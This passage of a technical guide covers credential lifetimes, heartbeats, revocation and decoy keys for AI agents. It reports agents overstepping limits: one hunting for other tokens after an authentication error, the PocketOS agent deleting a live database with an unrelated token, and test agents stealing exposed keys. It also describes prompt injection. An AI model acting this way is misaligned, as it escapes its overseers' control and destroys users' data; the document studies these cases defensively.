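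The two levels resemble a refresh token and an access token, since a refresh token can't reach the databases either. AgentBound also requires fetching the current rules at each renewal and narrowing the permissions to the task. An ordinary issuer could do both, but OAuth doesn't require it.

The evidence for AgentBound is thin so far. Kaul and colleagues define a benchmark but report no results. They exclude prompt injection from their threat model and assume that every action passes through AgentBound and that nobody has compromised it. An agent with a spare API key could bypass it, which is another reason to complete the inventory first.

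### Where the standards stand

OAuth 2.0 has no rules about when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting". Watson's draft would fill part of that gap, and the IETF's OAuth working group has adopted it. It is still a draft, last revised on 6 July 2026, and is intended to become an informational document.

The draft adds two fields to the issuer's reply. `refresh_token_timeout` is the number of seconds the agent can hold the refresh token without using it. `authorization_expires_in` is the number of seconds until the user's permission ends. Neither the refresh token nor the access token may outlast that permission.

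In Watson's example, a user allows access for ten days, and the issuer requires the application to renew at least every seven. On day 0, the reply shows a timeout of seven days and ten days of permission. On day 2, it shows seven and eight. On day 7, only three days of permission are left, so both fields show three.

If the engineer approved the migration for 24 hours at a time, the agent would learn at 08:00 on Monday that its permission ends in 86,400 seconds. Its 30-day refresh token would have to expire then too. The agent's software could send her a reminder beforehand, and if she reapproved the run on Tuesday, the issuer should extend the existing refresh token so that the agent wouldn't have to start again. Watson expects interruptions to be worst for applications that run in the background, as this migration does.

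The draft doesn't require an issuer to set any limit. A missing field can mean that the issuer allows indefinite access or, unless its published settings indicate otherwise, that it doesn't support the draft. An agent's software therefore can't treat a missing field as a promise of unlimited access. When a refresh token covers several permissions with different end dates, the issuer should report the earliest date.

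Work on agents' credentials is at an earlier stage. The charter of the IETF's OAuth working group now covers authorizing automated agents that act for users, including across several organisations. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it "has no formal standing in the IETF standards process", according to the notice on Watson's first version, which predates the group's adoption of it.

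In *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho (2026) apply existing standards to agents that call each other instead of inventing a new protocol. They also contributed to a broader framework for agent authentication. In July 2026, WIMSE, the IETF working group on the identity of programs that span several systems, was discussing whether to adopt that framework.

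| Draft | Status in July 2026 | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh token and authorization expiry (Watson) | OAuth working group document | Agents learn when their permission ends |
| Identity chaining across domains | OAuth working group document, approved for publication | A token from one organisation can lead to one from another |
| Agent authentication framework | Individual draft; WIMSE is discussing adoption | Existing standards fit together for agents |
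| Credential delegation (Sweeney) | Individual draft | A broker makes calls for the agent and revokes whole chains |
| Credential broker (Hartman) | Individual draft | Agents get short-lived substitutes for stored credentials |
| Delegated refresh tokens (Zhu) | Individual draft | Agents can renew while the user is offline |

An engineer buying software this year can reasonably ask whether it supports the expiry fields, but complying with an individual draft doesn't mean complying with a standard.

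### Leases

The idea of access that lapses unless renewed is much older than AI agents. In 1989, Gray and Cheriton proposed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A lease gives a computer certain rights over its copy for a fixed period. If the computer crashes or loses its connection, the server can't reach it to revoke those rights, but it only has to wait for the lease to expire. Google's Chubby and the open-source ZooKeeper later used the same principle to coordinate groups of servers.

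As with a lease, the issuer of an access token can end access by declining to renew it, but access continues until the current token expires. The migration's sub-agents hold one-hour tokens, so if the engineer shuts down the main agent at 14:00, a sub-agent that renewed its token at 13:59 can keep working until 14:59.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) calls such sub-agents "zombie agents" and proposes a much shorter kind of lease. The parent agent sends a signed message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds, and a sub-agent can log in only with a recent one. Each service can check the heartbeat itself, even if it has lost contact with the issuer, whereas in Chubby and ZooKeeper a computer has to contact the coordinating service to find out whether a lease is still valid.

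### How heartbeat-bound credentials work

During setup, the parent creates a key pair for signing heartbeats, and each service stores the public key. Each sub-agent gets its own key and a credential that ties it to the parent. The scheme then repeats three steps.

1. **The parent generates a heartbeat.** It divides the time by the heartbeat interval and rounds down to get the number of the current period. It combines that number with its public key in a cryptographic fingerprint, signs the result and sends it to the sub-agents.
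2. **The sub-agent proves its identity.** The service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with the period number and the parent's signature.
3. **The service verifies the proof.** It checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent signed it, that the sub-agent belongs to that parent, and that the sub-agent's own signature is valid. It needs only the stored public key and its own clock.

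If the parent stops, the heartbeats stop, and its sub-agents lose access without anyone having to contact them. The longest they can continue is:

Wmax + Δh + ε

Here Wmax is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's.

Deochake recommends a heartbeat interval of 10 seconds with a maximum age of 30 seconds. A service then accepts a heartbeat from the current ten-second period or any of the previous three. If the parent sends a heartbeat at the start of a period and then stops, that heartbeat works for the rest of the period and the next three, or 40 seconds. If the parent stops at the end of a period, its last heartbeat works for only 30 more seconds. A clock error of up to one second raises the worst case to 41 seconds.

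At two calls a second, the migration could make 80 more calls in 40 seconds, compared with 7,200 in an hour. This is the 90-fold improvement Deochake reports, and it depends on comparing with one-hour tokens. Compared with five-minute tokens, the improvement is 7.5-fold (300 seconds ÷ 40 seconds).

### The tests

The measured delays were close to the limits given by the formula. With 10-second heartbeats, the longest delay was 39.2 seconds, and the limit was 40. In one test with three levels of agents, access ended after 8.16 seconds, although the limit was 8. Deochake counts this 0.16-second overrun as a pass, even though the paper presents the limit as guaranteed.

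Deochake also tested the scheme on agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and doing software work in an isolated environment. Five worker agents were making calls when Deochake shut down the agent in charge. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended. With heartbeats and a 20-second limit, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none.

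The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so the totals mostly depend on how long each group could keep making calls. The first group would have made about 14,000 calls over a full hour but at most about 1,200 with five-minute tokens, so shorter tokens alone provide much of the benefit.

In another test, a worker was prompted to ignore authentication errors and continue. Safety rules inside the agent's software failed to stop it, and it made 20 calls after its access should have ended. With heartbeats, the worker tried ten calls and the service refused them all. Any credential the service itself rejects would have had the same effect, so this is evidence for enforcing limits outside the agent more than for heartbeats in particular. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, shutting down the top one cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

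### What heartbeats can't do

Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce valid heartbeats until the services are notified that the key is no longer valid. That notice can only reach them over the network, so the scheme loses its main advantage in this case. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware.

A hijacked parent is a problem even if nobody steals its key, because it keeps sending heartbeats until somebody shuts it down. Heartbeats limit how long access lasts after the shutdown, but they don't help anyone notice the hijacking. In the migration, it would be safer for the broker to send the heartbeats than for the main agent, because the broker could stop as soon as the monitoring system raised an alert.

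Lost heartbeats also stop legitimate work. If delivery fails for 40 seconds, every sub-agent loses access, even though nobody wanted to stop the run. In Deochake's simulation, losing 10% of the messages at random blocked only 0.15% of legitimate logins, because a sub-agent had to miss several heartbeats in a row. Real failures often happen together, though, so random loss rates are a poor guide to what will happen if the computer that sends the heartbeats takes two minutes to restart.

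The parent can send heartbeats in advance, but the sub-agents can then keep working after a shutdown until those heartbeats run out. Sending five minutes' worth would let the migration survive the restart, but the delay between a shutdown and the sub-agents stopping would again be roughly that of a five-minute token.

Deochake suggests giving the underlying token a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeats set the real limit. That is safe only if every service checks the heartbeats. If only the old database checked them, a stolen token could work at the new one for a day. The engineer should keep the one-hour lifetime until she has tested both databases.

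For this migration, heartbeats may not be worth the trouble. She would have to change how both databases check credentials, and all of Deochake's network tests ran on a single workstation. A broker with one-hour tokens needs no such change, and she could shorten the tokens to 21 minutes without exceeding the failure rate the company accepts for exact-expiry renewals. Heartbeats make more sense when a company must be able to stop every agent within a minute, or when its services often lose contact with the issuer.

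## Handling a credential that expires in mid-task

At 05:36 on Tuesday, the migration's four sub-agents have copied 60 of 100 equal-sized tables and are starting on the next four. The new database refuses a batch of rows from one of them because the access token is no longer valid. It will be more than two hours before anyone is at work. The right response depends on why the database refused the call, and its reply may not give the reason.

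### Four reasons for a refusal

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines the error codes that a service returns when it refuses a bearer token. The code `invalid_token` covers expired, revoked and malformed tokens, while `insufficient_scope` means that the call needs wider permissions than the token gives. The service can include an explanation with the code, but doesn't have to. The paper defines no code for an unreachable issuer.

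| Cause | What the database returns | What happens at renewal | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The access token has expired | 401, `invalid_token` | The issuer supplies a new token | Renew and repeat the call |
| Somebody has revoked the grant | 401, `invalid_token` | The issuer returns `invalid_grant` | Stop all five agents and tell the engineer |
| The token lacks a permission | 403, `insufficient_scope` | A new token with the same permissions fails too | Ask the engineer |
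| The issuer is unreachable | 401 once the token expires, or a general server error | No answer | Wait and try again |

The agent can't distinguish the first two rows, but the broker has each token's scheduled expiry time. This token was issued at 04:36, so it has expired on schedule. The broker should have replaced it at 05:16, but its log shows that the issuer hasn't responded since then, so the agents have to wait.

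If the database had refused the same token at 05:00, expiry could not have been the reason. Jones and Hardt allow a client to request a new token after any `invalid_token` error, but that would be a mistake here. An administrator who saw something suspicious might have revoked only the access token, and the agent could then use the refresh token to get a new one. If a token is refused before it expires, the broker should stop renewing until a person has investigated.

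The error code at renewal is just as broad. Oracle's *Response Errors in Step Two and in the Refresh Token Response* lists invalid, expired and revoked refresh tokens together under `invalid_grant`. The ambiguity matters less here because in all three cases the work has to stop until somebody approves it again.

A missing permission usually affects only part of the job. The database's reply can include the name of the missing permission, and the broker should pass that wording to the engineer unchanged. The agents can set aside the affected table and continue with the others.

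Ordinary software, not the language model, should decide what to do when a credential expires. According to *Credential Lifecycle*, an unsigned guide for developers, an agent whose token expires mid-task either retries in a loop or gives up. Claude Code follows a fixed rule for expired cloud credentials. According to Anthropic, it discards its stored copy, retries up to twice and then reports the error so that the user can sign in again. Earlier versions used all their retries on a failing Google Cloud credential before showing the error.

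### Making an interruption safe

Revocation comes without warning, so the agents can't leave saving their work until they have to stop. They need to save it continuously.

Suppose each pair of calls reads one batch of rows and then writes it, so that a table takes 1,296 batches. If the new database commits a table only when it is complete, an interruption can discard four nearly finished tables, or 86 minutes of the run. If it commits every batch, the four sub-agents can lose at most four batches, or about four seconds of work.

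The new database should also store the progress record and commit it in the same transaction as the rows. The record then always matches the rows, and a sub-agent that resumes can look up the last completed batch.

Repeating a call after a 401 error is safe because the database did nothing the first time. Repeating one after a lost reply is riskier because the write may have gone through. If the write sets a row to a given value, doing it twice leaves the same result. A repeated payment or email takes effect twice, so a retry must carry the same identifier as the original request, as it does under a call limit.

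The model should not generate that identifier. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) tested an agent with a simulated bank that used references to detect duplicate payments. When the agent was restored to a point before a payment it had already made, it paid again under a new reference in all ten trials. Ten runs without restoration produced no duplicates. The test used only one model, but the problem seems to be widespread, since none of the 12 agent frameworks surveyed in the paper guarantees that a call takes effect exactly once. In the migration, a simple program can build the identifier from the table and batch numbers, which stay the same however often the agent restarts.

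Zhu and Wang (2026) add a rule for the receiving service in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. If a request arrives again with the same identifier and contents, the service returns the original receipt and does nothing else. If the identifier is the same but the contents differ, it rejects the request.

Some cleanup, such as deleting temporary files that contain customer data, must happen after the agents have lost access. A small separate program can do this with a credential that the engineer approves at the start. The credential allows the program to delete files in the run's temporary folder, but not to read them or access either database. It can safely stay valid for an hour after the run's deadline because the agents never hold it.

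Expiry, unlike revocation, is predictable, so the broker can warn the agents. How much warning they need depends on the size of each commit. Access ends at 08:00 on Tuesday unless the engineer renews her 24-hour approval by then. Agents that commit whole tables shouldn't start a table after 06:34, because each takes a sub-agent 86 minutes. Agents that commit batches can work until just before 08:00.

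The agent's notes can also go out of date during a long pause. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring an agent's saved state doesn't restore the outside services it depends on. If the engineer corrects table 12 by hand during the pause, the agent's note that table 12 matches the original is no longer true. The agent should compare the two databases again before relying on earlier checks.

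### Keeping credentials out of saved state

Software that saves an agent's progress often saves a lot of other data too. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems and found three main approaches. LangGraph saves the agent's messages and intermediate results after every step. Cline, a coding agent, copies every file in the project folder, including files excluded from the project's version control. E2B, which runs agents on isolated cloud machines, can save the whole machine, including its memory and running programs. None of the three deletes old copies by default.

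Each approach can capture credentials, because a token may appear in a tool's reply, a configuration file or a running program's memory. Developers often keep files containing secrets out of version control, and a tool that copies those files defeats the precaution. If the engineer saved an hourly copy of the whole machine running the migration, she would have 21 copies by 05:36, each containing whatever tokens the agents held at the time.

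If the issuer rotates refresh tokens, any of those copies probably contains a cancelled one, and an agent that used it after a restore would trigger the issuer's theft detection. Restoring a copy is more dangerous if the engineer withdrew a permanent key by deleting it from a configuration file without revoking it at the issuer, because the restored file contains the key again and the key still works.

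Single-use approvals can come back in the same way. In a second test by Zheng and colleagues, a restored agent still held an approval that it had already used. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both attempts, while a service that kept a record of used approvals rejected it. Two attempts are very few, but the result follows from how the services check approvals. Zheng and colleagues also cite a bug report about HashiCorp's Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which single-use tokens reappeared after Vault was restored from a saved copy. Restoring an issuer's database must therefore not erase its record of the credentials it has invalidated.

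Zhu and Wang draw a general rule from cases like these. They wrote it for agents that modify their own code, but it applies to any agent that somebody replaces, copies or restores. Under their protocol, an agent doesn't inherit an earlier version's access just because it has the same contents. A restored copy gets a new identity, needs a new authorisation, and doesn't get back any allowance the earlier version used. The old version loses access in the same transaction that gives access to the new one, so the two can never act at once. If one agent becomes two, they divide its remaining allowance, so copying can't increase the total.

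The protocol also keeps a permanent list of revoked ancestors and checks it at every protected action, so a copy that was offline during the revocation loses its access the next time it tries to act. Zhu and Wang prove these properties on the assumption that every relevant action passes through their checks. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 64 test replays, but it doesn't verify who is calling it, so the results are better evidence that the rules are consistent than that a company could deploy them. *Agent libOS (2026)* similarly checks the current permissions when it starts a new agent from a saved copy, and drops any that have expired or been revoked.

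The migration needs only a simple version of this. Its saved state should contain the number of the last batch and a note of which tables each sub-agent needs, with no tokens. The agents then resume as follows:

1. The broker ends any access that the earlier copies of the sub-agents still have.
2. It repeats its usual renewal checks.
3. It gives each sub-agent a new identity and a new token, and subtracts the calls already made from any call limit.
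4. Each sub-agent reads its progress from the new database and continues with the next batch.

### When a refused agent finds another credential

An ordinary program reports an error or stops when its token fails, but an agent may try to work around the failure. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching for other tokens instead of asking for permission. Anthropic classes this as overeager behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. It gives no count of such cases, so it isn't clear how common they are.

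The best-known case with serious damage happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data (Crane, 2026)*, written by the company's founder, describes a coding agent that encountered a credential mismatch during routine work in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do so, the agent used a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. The company had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to everything in its account with Railway, the hosting provider. A single call deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

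In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account and confirms that the agent used a long-lived, account-wide token from the user's machine. He and Crane differ on who was to blame for the token's broad access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data, which Crane didn't know when he wrote.

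Crane also quotes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whatever the cause. The token and the call are better evidence, and both companies agree on those.

Neither case is known to have involved an expired token, but an expired token produces the same kind of error. Short lifetimes can therefore backfire when the agent also has access to a permanent key, because they cause more refusals, and after each one the agent may look for another credential.

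Instructions alone are not enough. Crane says his project's rules told the agent not to take destructive actions unless asked. Automatic checks help but miss some cases. Anthropic tested Claude Code's checker on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it let 17% through.

It is safer to leave no other credentials where the agent can find them. The migration should run on its own machine, which has none of the engineer's files or browser logins and can connect only to the broker and the two databases.

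When the broker receives `invalid_grant`, it should suspend the run, alert the engineer, and prevent the model from making any more tool calls. Claude Code similarly ends an unattended process after its checker has repeatedly blocked actions. For a revoked grant, one refusal is enough to stop the run, because somebody has already decided to withdraw access.

### Failing closed or allowing a few minutes

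A service fails closed if it refuses a request when it can't confirm that the caller still has permission. Zhu and Wang require this, so that a service never treats missing information as permission when a timer runs out. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does the same when it can't renew a login, and requests fail until the user signs in again. The alternative is a grace period, during which the service still accepts a credential for a short time after it expires.

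Failing closed is right for the outage at 05:36. If the issuer comes back at 05:46 and the broker tries it once a minute, the sub-agents lose about 11 minutes, and the run has a 12-hour margin. Accepting expired tokens would save little time. It would also be risky, because the databases can't check whether somebody has revoked the grant while the issuer is down, and the agents are reading customer data that the company couldn't take back once stolen.

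A grace period makes more sense at the end of the job, when the agent switches the company's applications from the old database to the new one. Suppose this normally takes four minutes, during which customers can't place orders. The broker should start the switch only with plenty of time left on the token. But if the switch starts with 20 minutes left, takes 22 because of a slow connection, and an issuer outage prevents renewal, the token expires two minutes before the switch finishes. Stopping there would leave customers unable to place orders until the issuer recovers.

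The engineer could allow five extra minutes for that operation alone. This fits within the longest acceptable lifetime for these tokens, which was 4,000 seconds, because a one-hour token uses 3,600 seconds and leaves 6 minutes and 40 seconds. The databases should still refuse any token known to be revoked, and should alert the engineer whenever they use the allowance. She has to set the allowance before the run, as with the exception for the backup.

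Railway chose a different kind of delay after the PocketOS deletion. Its dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab says both now allow 48 hours. This delays the effect of an action without extending anyone's access, so a company can cut off an agent immediately and still undo what it did. The engineer can get similar protection by keeping the old database in read-only form for two days after the switch.

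## Revoking access on suspicious activity

Suppose that at 23:00 on Monday, the company's monitoring system raises an alert about the migration. In the last ten minutes, the agents have read 900 batches of customer rows and written only 300, although the two numbers should match. The engineer's next approval is due at 08:00, and until then the agents can keep renewing their tokens. Somebody, or some automatic rule, has to decide whether to end their access now. The response should go in this order:

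1. Stop the broker from renewing, so that the agents can't replace whatever the company revokes.
2. Work out whether the evidence points to a stolen credential or to the agent itself. Replacing a stolen token shuts out the thief, but a hijacked agent simply receives the replacement.
3. Decide what to revoke: a token, the grant or the agent's whole identity.
4. Send the revocation to every enforcement point.
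5. Go through the inventory for anything the agent could have created or copied, and revoke that too.
6. Have a named person decide whether the run resumes.

### What should trigger a response

| Trigger | How the company would notice | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked token | A scanning tool finds it in a log or a public file | Nobody has used it yet |
| A reused refresh token | The issuer receives one that it has already cancelled | Two sub-agents shared it, or the network lost a reply |
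| Use from a new place | A database receives calls from an unfamiliar network address | The company has changed its network |
| Calls outside the task | The calls don't match the job the engineer approved | The agent is working around an error |
| Prompt injection | A filter finds instructions in data the agent has read | The agent ignored them |
| A changed tool or model | The version or description differs from the approved one | A routine update |

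A new address is strong evidence of theft in the migration, because the run has its own machine and should never call from anywhere else. The evidence is weaker on an ordinary company network. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* explains that traffic to the issuer and traffic to the service can leave the network by different routes and arrive from different addresses. If the issuer receives an allowed address and the service doesn't, Microsoft by default issues a one-hour token that suspends the service's address check. An address check also doesn't detect a hijacked agent, because the agent still calls from its usual address.

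Hijacking is harder to detect because the credentials remain valid throughout. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as a way of bypassing authorization, in which the agent acts on text from an outside source with the authority of the person who assigned the task. A tool protected by permissions can also be a source of untrusted text. Any free-text field in the old customer database, for example, could contain an instruction. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checking each call against the task as well as the token. Comparing rows read with rows written is a crude way to do this.

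A changed tool or model is less urgent. The engineer approved a particular agent with particular tools, so after an update on Monday night, nobody has approved the new combination. Unless there is another sign of trouble, the broker can wait until the next renewal to request her approval.

### What survives each kind of revocation

| What the company revokes | What still works |
|---|---|
| The main agent's access token | The refresh token, which can obtain another, and the four sub-agents' tokens |
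| The refresh token | All five access tokens until they expire, and the grant, under which the issuer may supply a new refresh token |
| The grant | Access tokens already issued, at any service that only reads their signed contents, and any other grants the agent has |
| The agent's identity | The same access tokens, sub-agents with their own identities, keys from other issuers, and accounts the agent has created |

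Administrators can easily leave an attacker with access without realising it. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes an administrator who suspects an attack, disables the user's account and revokes its refresh tokens. An access token the attacker already has can keep working for up to 90 minutes afterwards. The revocation can end access sooner at services that subscribe to Microsoft's revocation events, so the administrator has to know which services do.

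If the company suspects the migration has been hijacked, it should revoke the grant and all five access tokens together, because revoking only the main agent's identity could leave the sub-agents copying data. If an access token leaks but the refresh token doesn't, the company can revoke just that access token and give the agent another, which delays the run by a few seconds.

### How a revocation reaches the databases

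If the databases only read a token's signed contents, the company has to wait for the token to expire. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* warns of the same delay in Azure DevOps, a service for software teams. Without pushed events, Azure DevOps can take up to an hour to respond when somebody deletes a user's account.

With **introspection**, the database asks the issuer about the token at every call. It refuses the first call after the revocation, but the migration generates 259,200 requests to the issuer and stops whenever the issuer is down. The database can cache each answer for, say, 30 seconds to reduce the load, but a revocation may then not take effect for up to 30 seconds.

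**Polling** means collecting the current revocation status at regular intervals and checking each call against a local copy. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) presents and tests a broker that works this way. The broker changes cloud systems for an agent after another component has approved each change and signed a certificate for it. The system keeps a current number, and each certificate carries the value from when it was signed. An administrator revokes certificates by raising the current number, and the broker rejects any certificate with a lower one.

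The broker polls for the current number every five seconds. If a revocation comes at a random moment between two polls, it should take effect after 2.5 seconds on average and five at most, plus a little network delay. He and Yu measured a mean of 2.6 seconds and a maximum of 5.2, close to the expected values, though they don't give the number of trials. At two calls a second, about ten more calls could go through in 5.2 seconds.

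In their timings, a check against the local copy, as in polling, took 0.03 milliseconds, and a check that contacted the revocation service, as in introspection, took 2.4 milliseconds. Over the whole migration, the slower check would add about ten minutes of waiting, spread across five agents. Introspection's dependence on the issuer is therefore a bigger drawback than its speed.

Polling depends on the revocation service too, but it can continue through a short interruption. The broker uses its local copy for five seconds and then fails closed until it reconnects. In 1,000 simulated cases with the revocation service cut off, the broker rejected every request once the copy was out of date.

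The 5.2-second figure applies only to changes that the broker has not yet started. To carry out a change on AWS, the broker obtains a temporary credential that lasts at least 900 seconds, and raising the number doesn't cancel a credential that has already been issued. The agent never receives this credential, which limits the danger, but someone who stole it from the broker could use it within its narrow permissions for up to 15 minutes.

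Raising the single number to stop one agent also cancels the outstanding certificates of all the others, which then need new approvals. That suits an emergency affecting the whole company. For one suspicious run, the databases should poll for a list of revoked grants and tokens. Two databases polling every five seconds would send 24 requests a minute, but 5,000 services doing the same would send 1,000 a second. He and Yu warn that frequent polling puts a heavy load on the revocation service in large deployments.

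With **pushed events**, the issuer notifies services when something changes, so they don't have to poll constantly. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework specifies how one system subscribes to another's security events and receives them as signed messages. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events, such as the end of a session or a change to a credential. The framework also lets a service collect events by polling.

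| Route | Delay after revocation | Calls possible at 2 a second | Calls possible at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a one-hour token to expire | Up to 1 hour | 7,200 | 360,000 |
| Introspection at every call | Until the next call | None | None |
| Polling every 5 seconds, as He and Yu measured it | Up to 5.2 seconds | About 10 | 520 |
| Pushed events, as Microsoft documents them | Up to 15 minutes | 1,800 | 90,000 |

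The figures for polling and pushed events are not directly comparable, because He and Yu tested three copies of one broker in a single cloud region, while Microsoft describes a worldwide service that aims to respond in near real time. Still, a 15-minute delay is three times the lifetime of a five-minute token. A company that cares most about the worst case may end access sooner by refusing to renew very short tokens than by relying on pushed events.

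### Microsoft's version of pushed events

Microsoft calls its system continuous access evaluation (CAE). Its services respond when somebody disables or deletes an account, changes its password, turns on multifactor authentication or revokes its refresh tokens, and most also respond when Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk. A refusal takes several steps:

1. The issuer sends the event to the service.
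2. The program presents an access token that has not expired.
3. The service refuses it and returns a "claim challenge", a message that the program needs a new token.
4. The program sends the challenge to the issuer with its refresh token.
5. The issuer checks the account again and asks the user to log in.

During an unattended run, nobody answers that request, so the agent stops, as it should after a revocation. But a password change is also on the list, so the engineer could accidentally stop the agent by changing their password, unless the agent has its own identity.

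The delay depends on the kind of change. Services enforce rules about network addresses instantly, but a change to an access policy or a group's membership can take up to a day. Microsoft has reduced this to two hours for some policy updates. Limiting a suspicious user's access by removing them from a group could therefore take far longer than cutting them off completely. For urgent changes, Microsoft advises revoking the user's sessions.

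Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours in CAE sessions because events can end access early. It had tried shorter lifetimes first but found they made applications less reliable without removing the risk. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that the longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If an event never reaches a service, a thief with a 28-hour token could make 201,600 calls at the migration's usual rate, more than three-quarters of the calls in the whole job. A company that relies on long tokens should make its services refuse requests when they lose contact with the source of events.

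Support for instant revocation is narrower for programs than for people. *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a post on 26 August about instantly revoking the tokens of service principals, the identities that Entra gives to programs. But according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and excludes managed identities. It would not protect the migration's databases.

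When revocation does work instantly, it can interrupt a job at any point. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, a guide to software that connects company directories, warns that long-running operations fail if an event arrives while they are running. The migration can tolerate this because it commits every batch.

### Why most alarms are wrong

Fast revocation is useful only if the alarm is right. Suppose a company has 1,000 agent runs a day and an attacker hijacks one of them. The monitoring system detects 95% of hijacked runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

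- Correct alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 a day
- False alarms: 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 a day
- Share of alarms that are correct: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 9.99) = 8.7%

If the company revoked access at every alarm, only about one revocation in twelve would stop a hijacked run. Over a year, it would stop about 347 hijacked runs and 3,646 legitimate ones, and miss 18 hijackings. Most alarms would be false even though the monitoring system is decent, because legitimate runs are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the hijackings do.

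Catching more hijackings barely changes this. Even if the system caught every one, only 9% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%. Requiring a second, independent alarm with the same error rates would raise it to 90%, although the company would then catch only 90% of hijackings. But real signals are rarely independent, since one software fault can make an agent both repeat its reads and query the wrong table.

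There are about 10.5 false alarms for every correct one, but responding to all of them still makes sense if stopping a hijacked run saves more than 10.5 times what it costs to stop a legitimate one. If a wrongful revocation costs $500 in lost work, each correct revocation has to prevent about $5,300 of harm. If a wrongful suspension costs $50 and suspension stops the attacker just as well, the figure falls to about $530. The company can therefore act on weaker evidence when the response costs less.

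### Narrow, suspend or revoke

**Narrowing** reduces what the agent can do while letting it continue to work. The broker could replace tokens that cover all 100 tables with tokens for only the four that the sub-agents are copying, and lower the limit on calls. Narrowing suits a weak signal, such as suspicious text in a customer record when the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

**Suspending** a run pauses it just as an expired work timer does, keeping the grant and the saved progress. The databases must also reject the current tokens, so a suspension has to reach them by the same fast route as a revocation.

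Revoking access ends the grant, so the engineer has to approve the run again before it can continue. This is appropriate when the company has confirmed a hijacking, or when a cancelled refresh token is used and nobody can explain why.

At 23:00 on Monday, the rule should suspend all five agents at once, because the company can't undo a theft of customer data. The delay will be short only if somebody can review the suspension promptly. If the person on call finds by 23:30 that a sub-agent was rereading a table after a failed check, the run loses half an hour of its 12-hour margin. With nobody on call, it loses nine hours, and a second false alarm the next night would use up the rest.

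Existing identity systems offer few responses for agents between allowing access and blocking it. A service can ask a person who behaves oddly for a second factor, but Microsoft's *Workload identity* notes that a program can't provide one. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)*, blocking is the only control available for non-human identities. Microsoft now has a separate kind of identity for AI agents, but a post on its community site describes the controls for it as very limited. A company that wants to narrow a run's access or suspend the run will probably have to build that into its own broker or gateway.

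### Decoy credentials

Signals that legitimate work should never produce cause fewer false alarms. One such signal is the use of a decoy credential, a fake key that gives access to nothing and raises an alarm when used. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys on AI agents that were trying to copy protected records from a mock service.

In the first test, a debugging page on the service exposed a working key, and the decoys were elsewhere. The agent ignored the decoys, took the real key and copied the records in six calls. Ghifiardi then replaced the key on the debugging page with a decoy and compared three versions of the service, with 20 sessions for each.

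| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent copied the records | Sessions in which the service cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Exposes the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Exposes a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented the theft. The decoy prevented nothing more, but it identified the attacking agent, so the gateway in front of the service could block that agent for 15 minutes.

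A further test measured how quickly an alarm could lead to a refusal. An attacking program with a valid token logged in to a decoy server, which alerted the gateway. The gateway refused the program's next request for the records no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began. The token was still valid, but the gateway was blocking the program that held it. All 100 legitimate requests from another program succeeded. An earlier version took 266 milliseconds, and two measurements are too few to predict the delay on a busy system.

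The last tests involved groups of agents with different roles. In one group, the gateway cut off three of the five attackers 39, 54 and 59 seconds after showing them the decoy. Most of that time passed before the agents tried the key, since the gateway blocked each agent the first time it used the key. The gateway refused 58 later requests from them and didn't block the others. None of the attackers copied any records, but they had been sending their export requests to an address that didn't exist.

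In another group, the gateway cut off a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page and chose the decoy key it found there. In a different group, the legitimate agent saw the decoy and left it alone. Two cases are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the first contradicts the assumption that only attackers touch decoys. Ghifiardi therefore recommends limited, reversible responses. All these tests used small models and one artificial target, so larger models may behave differently.

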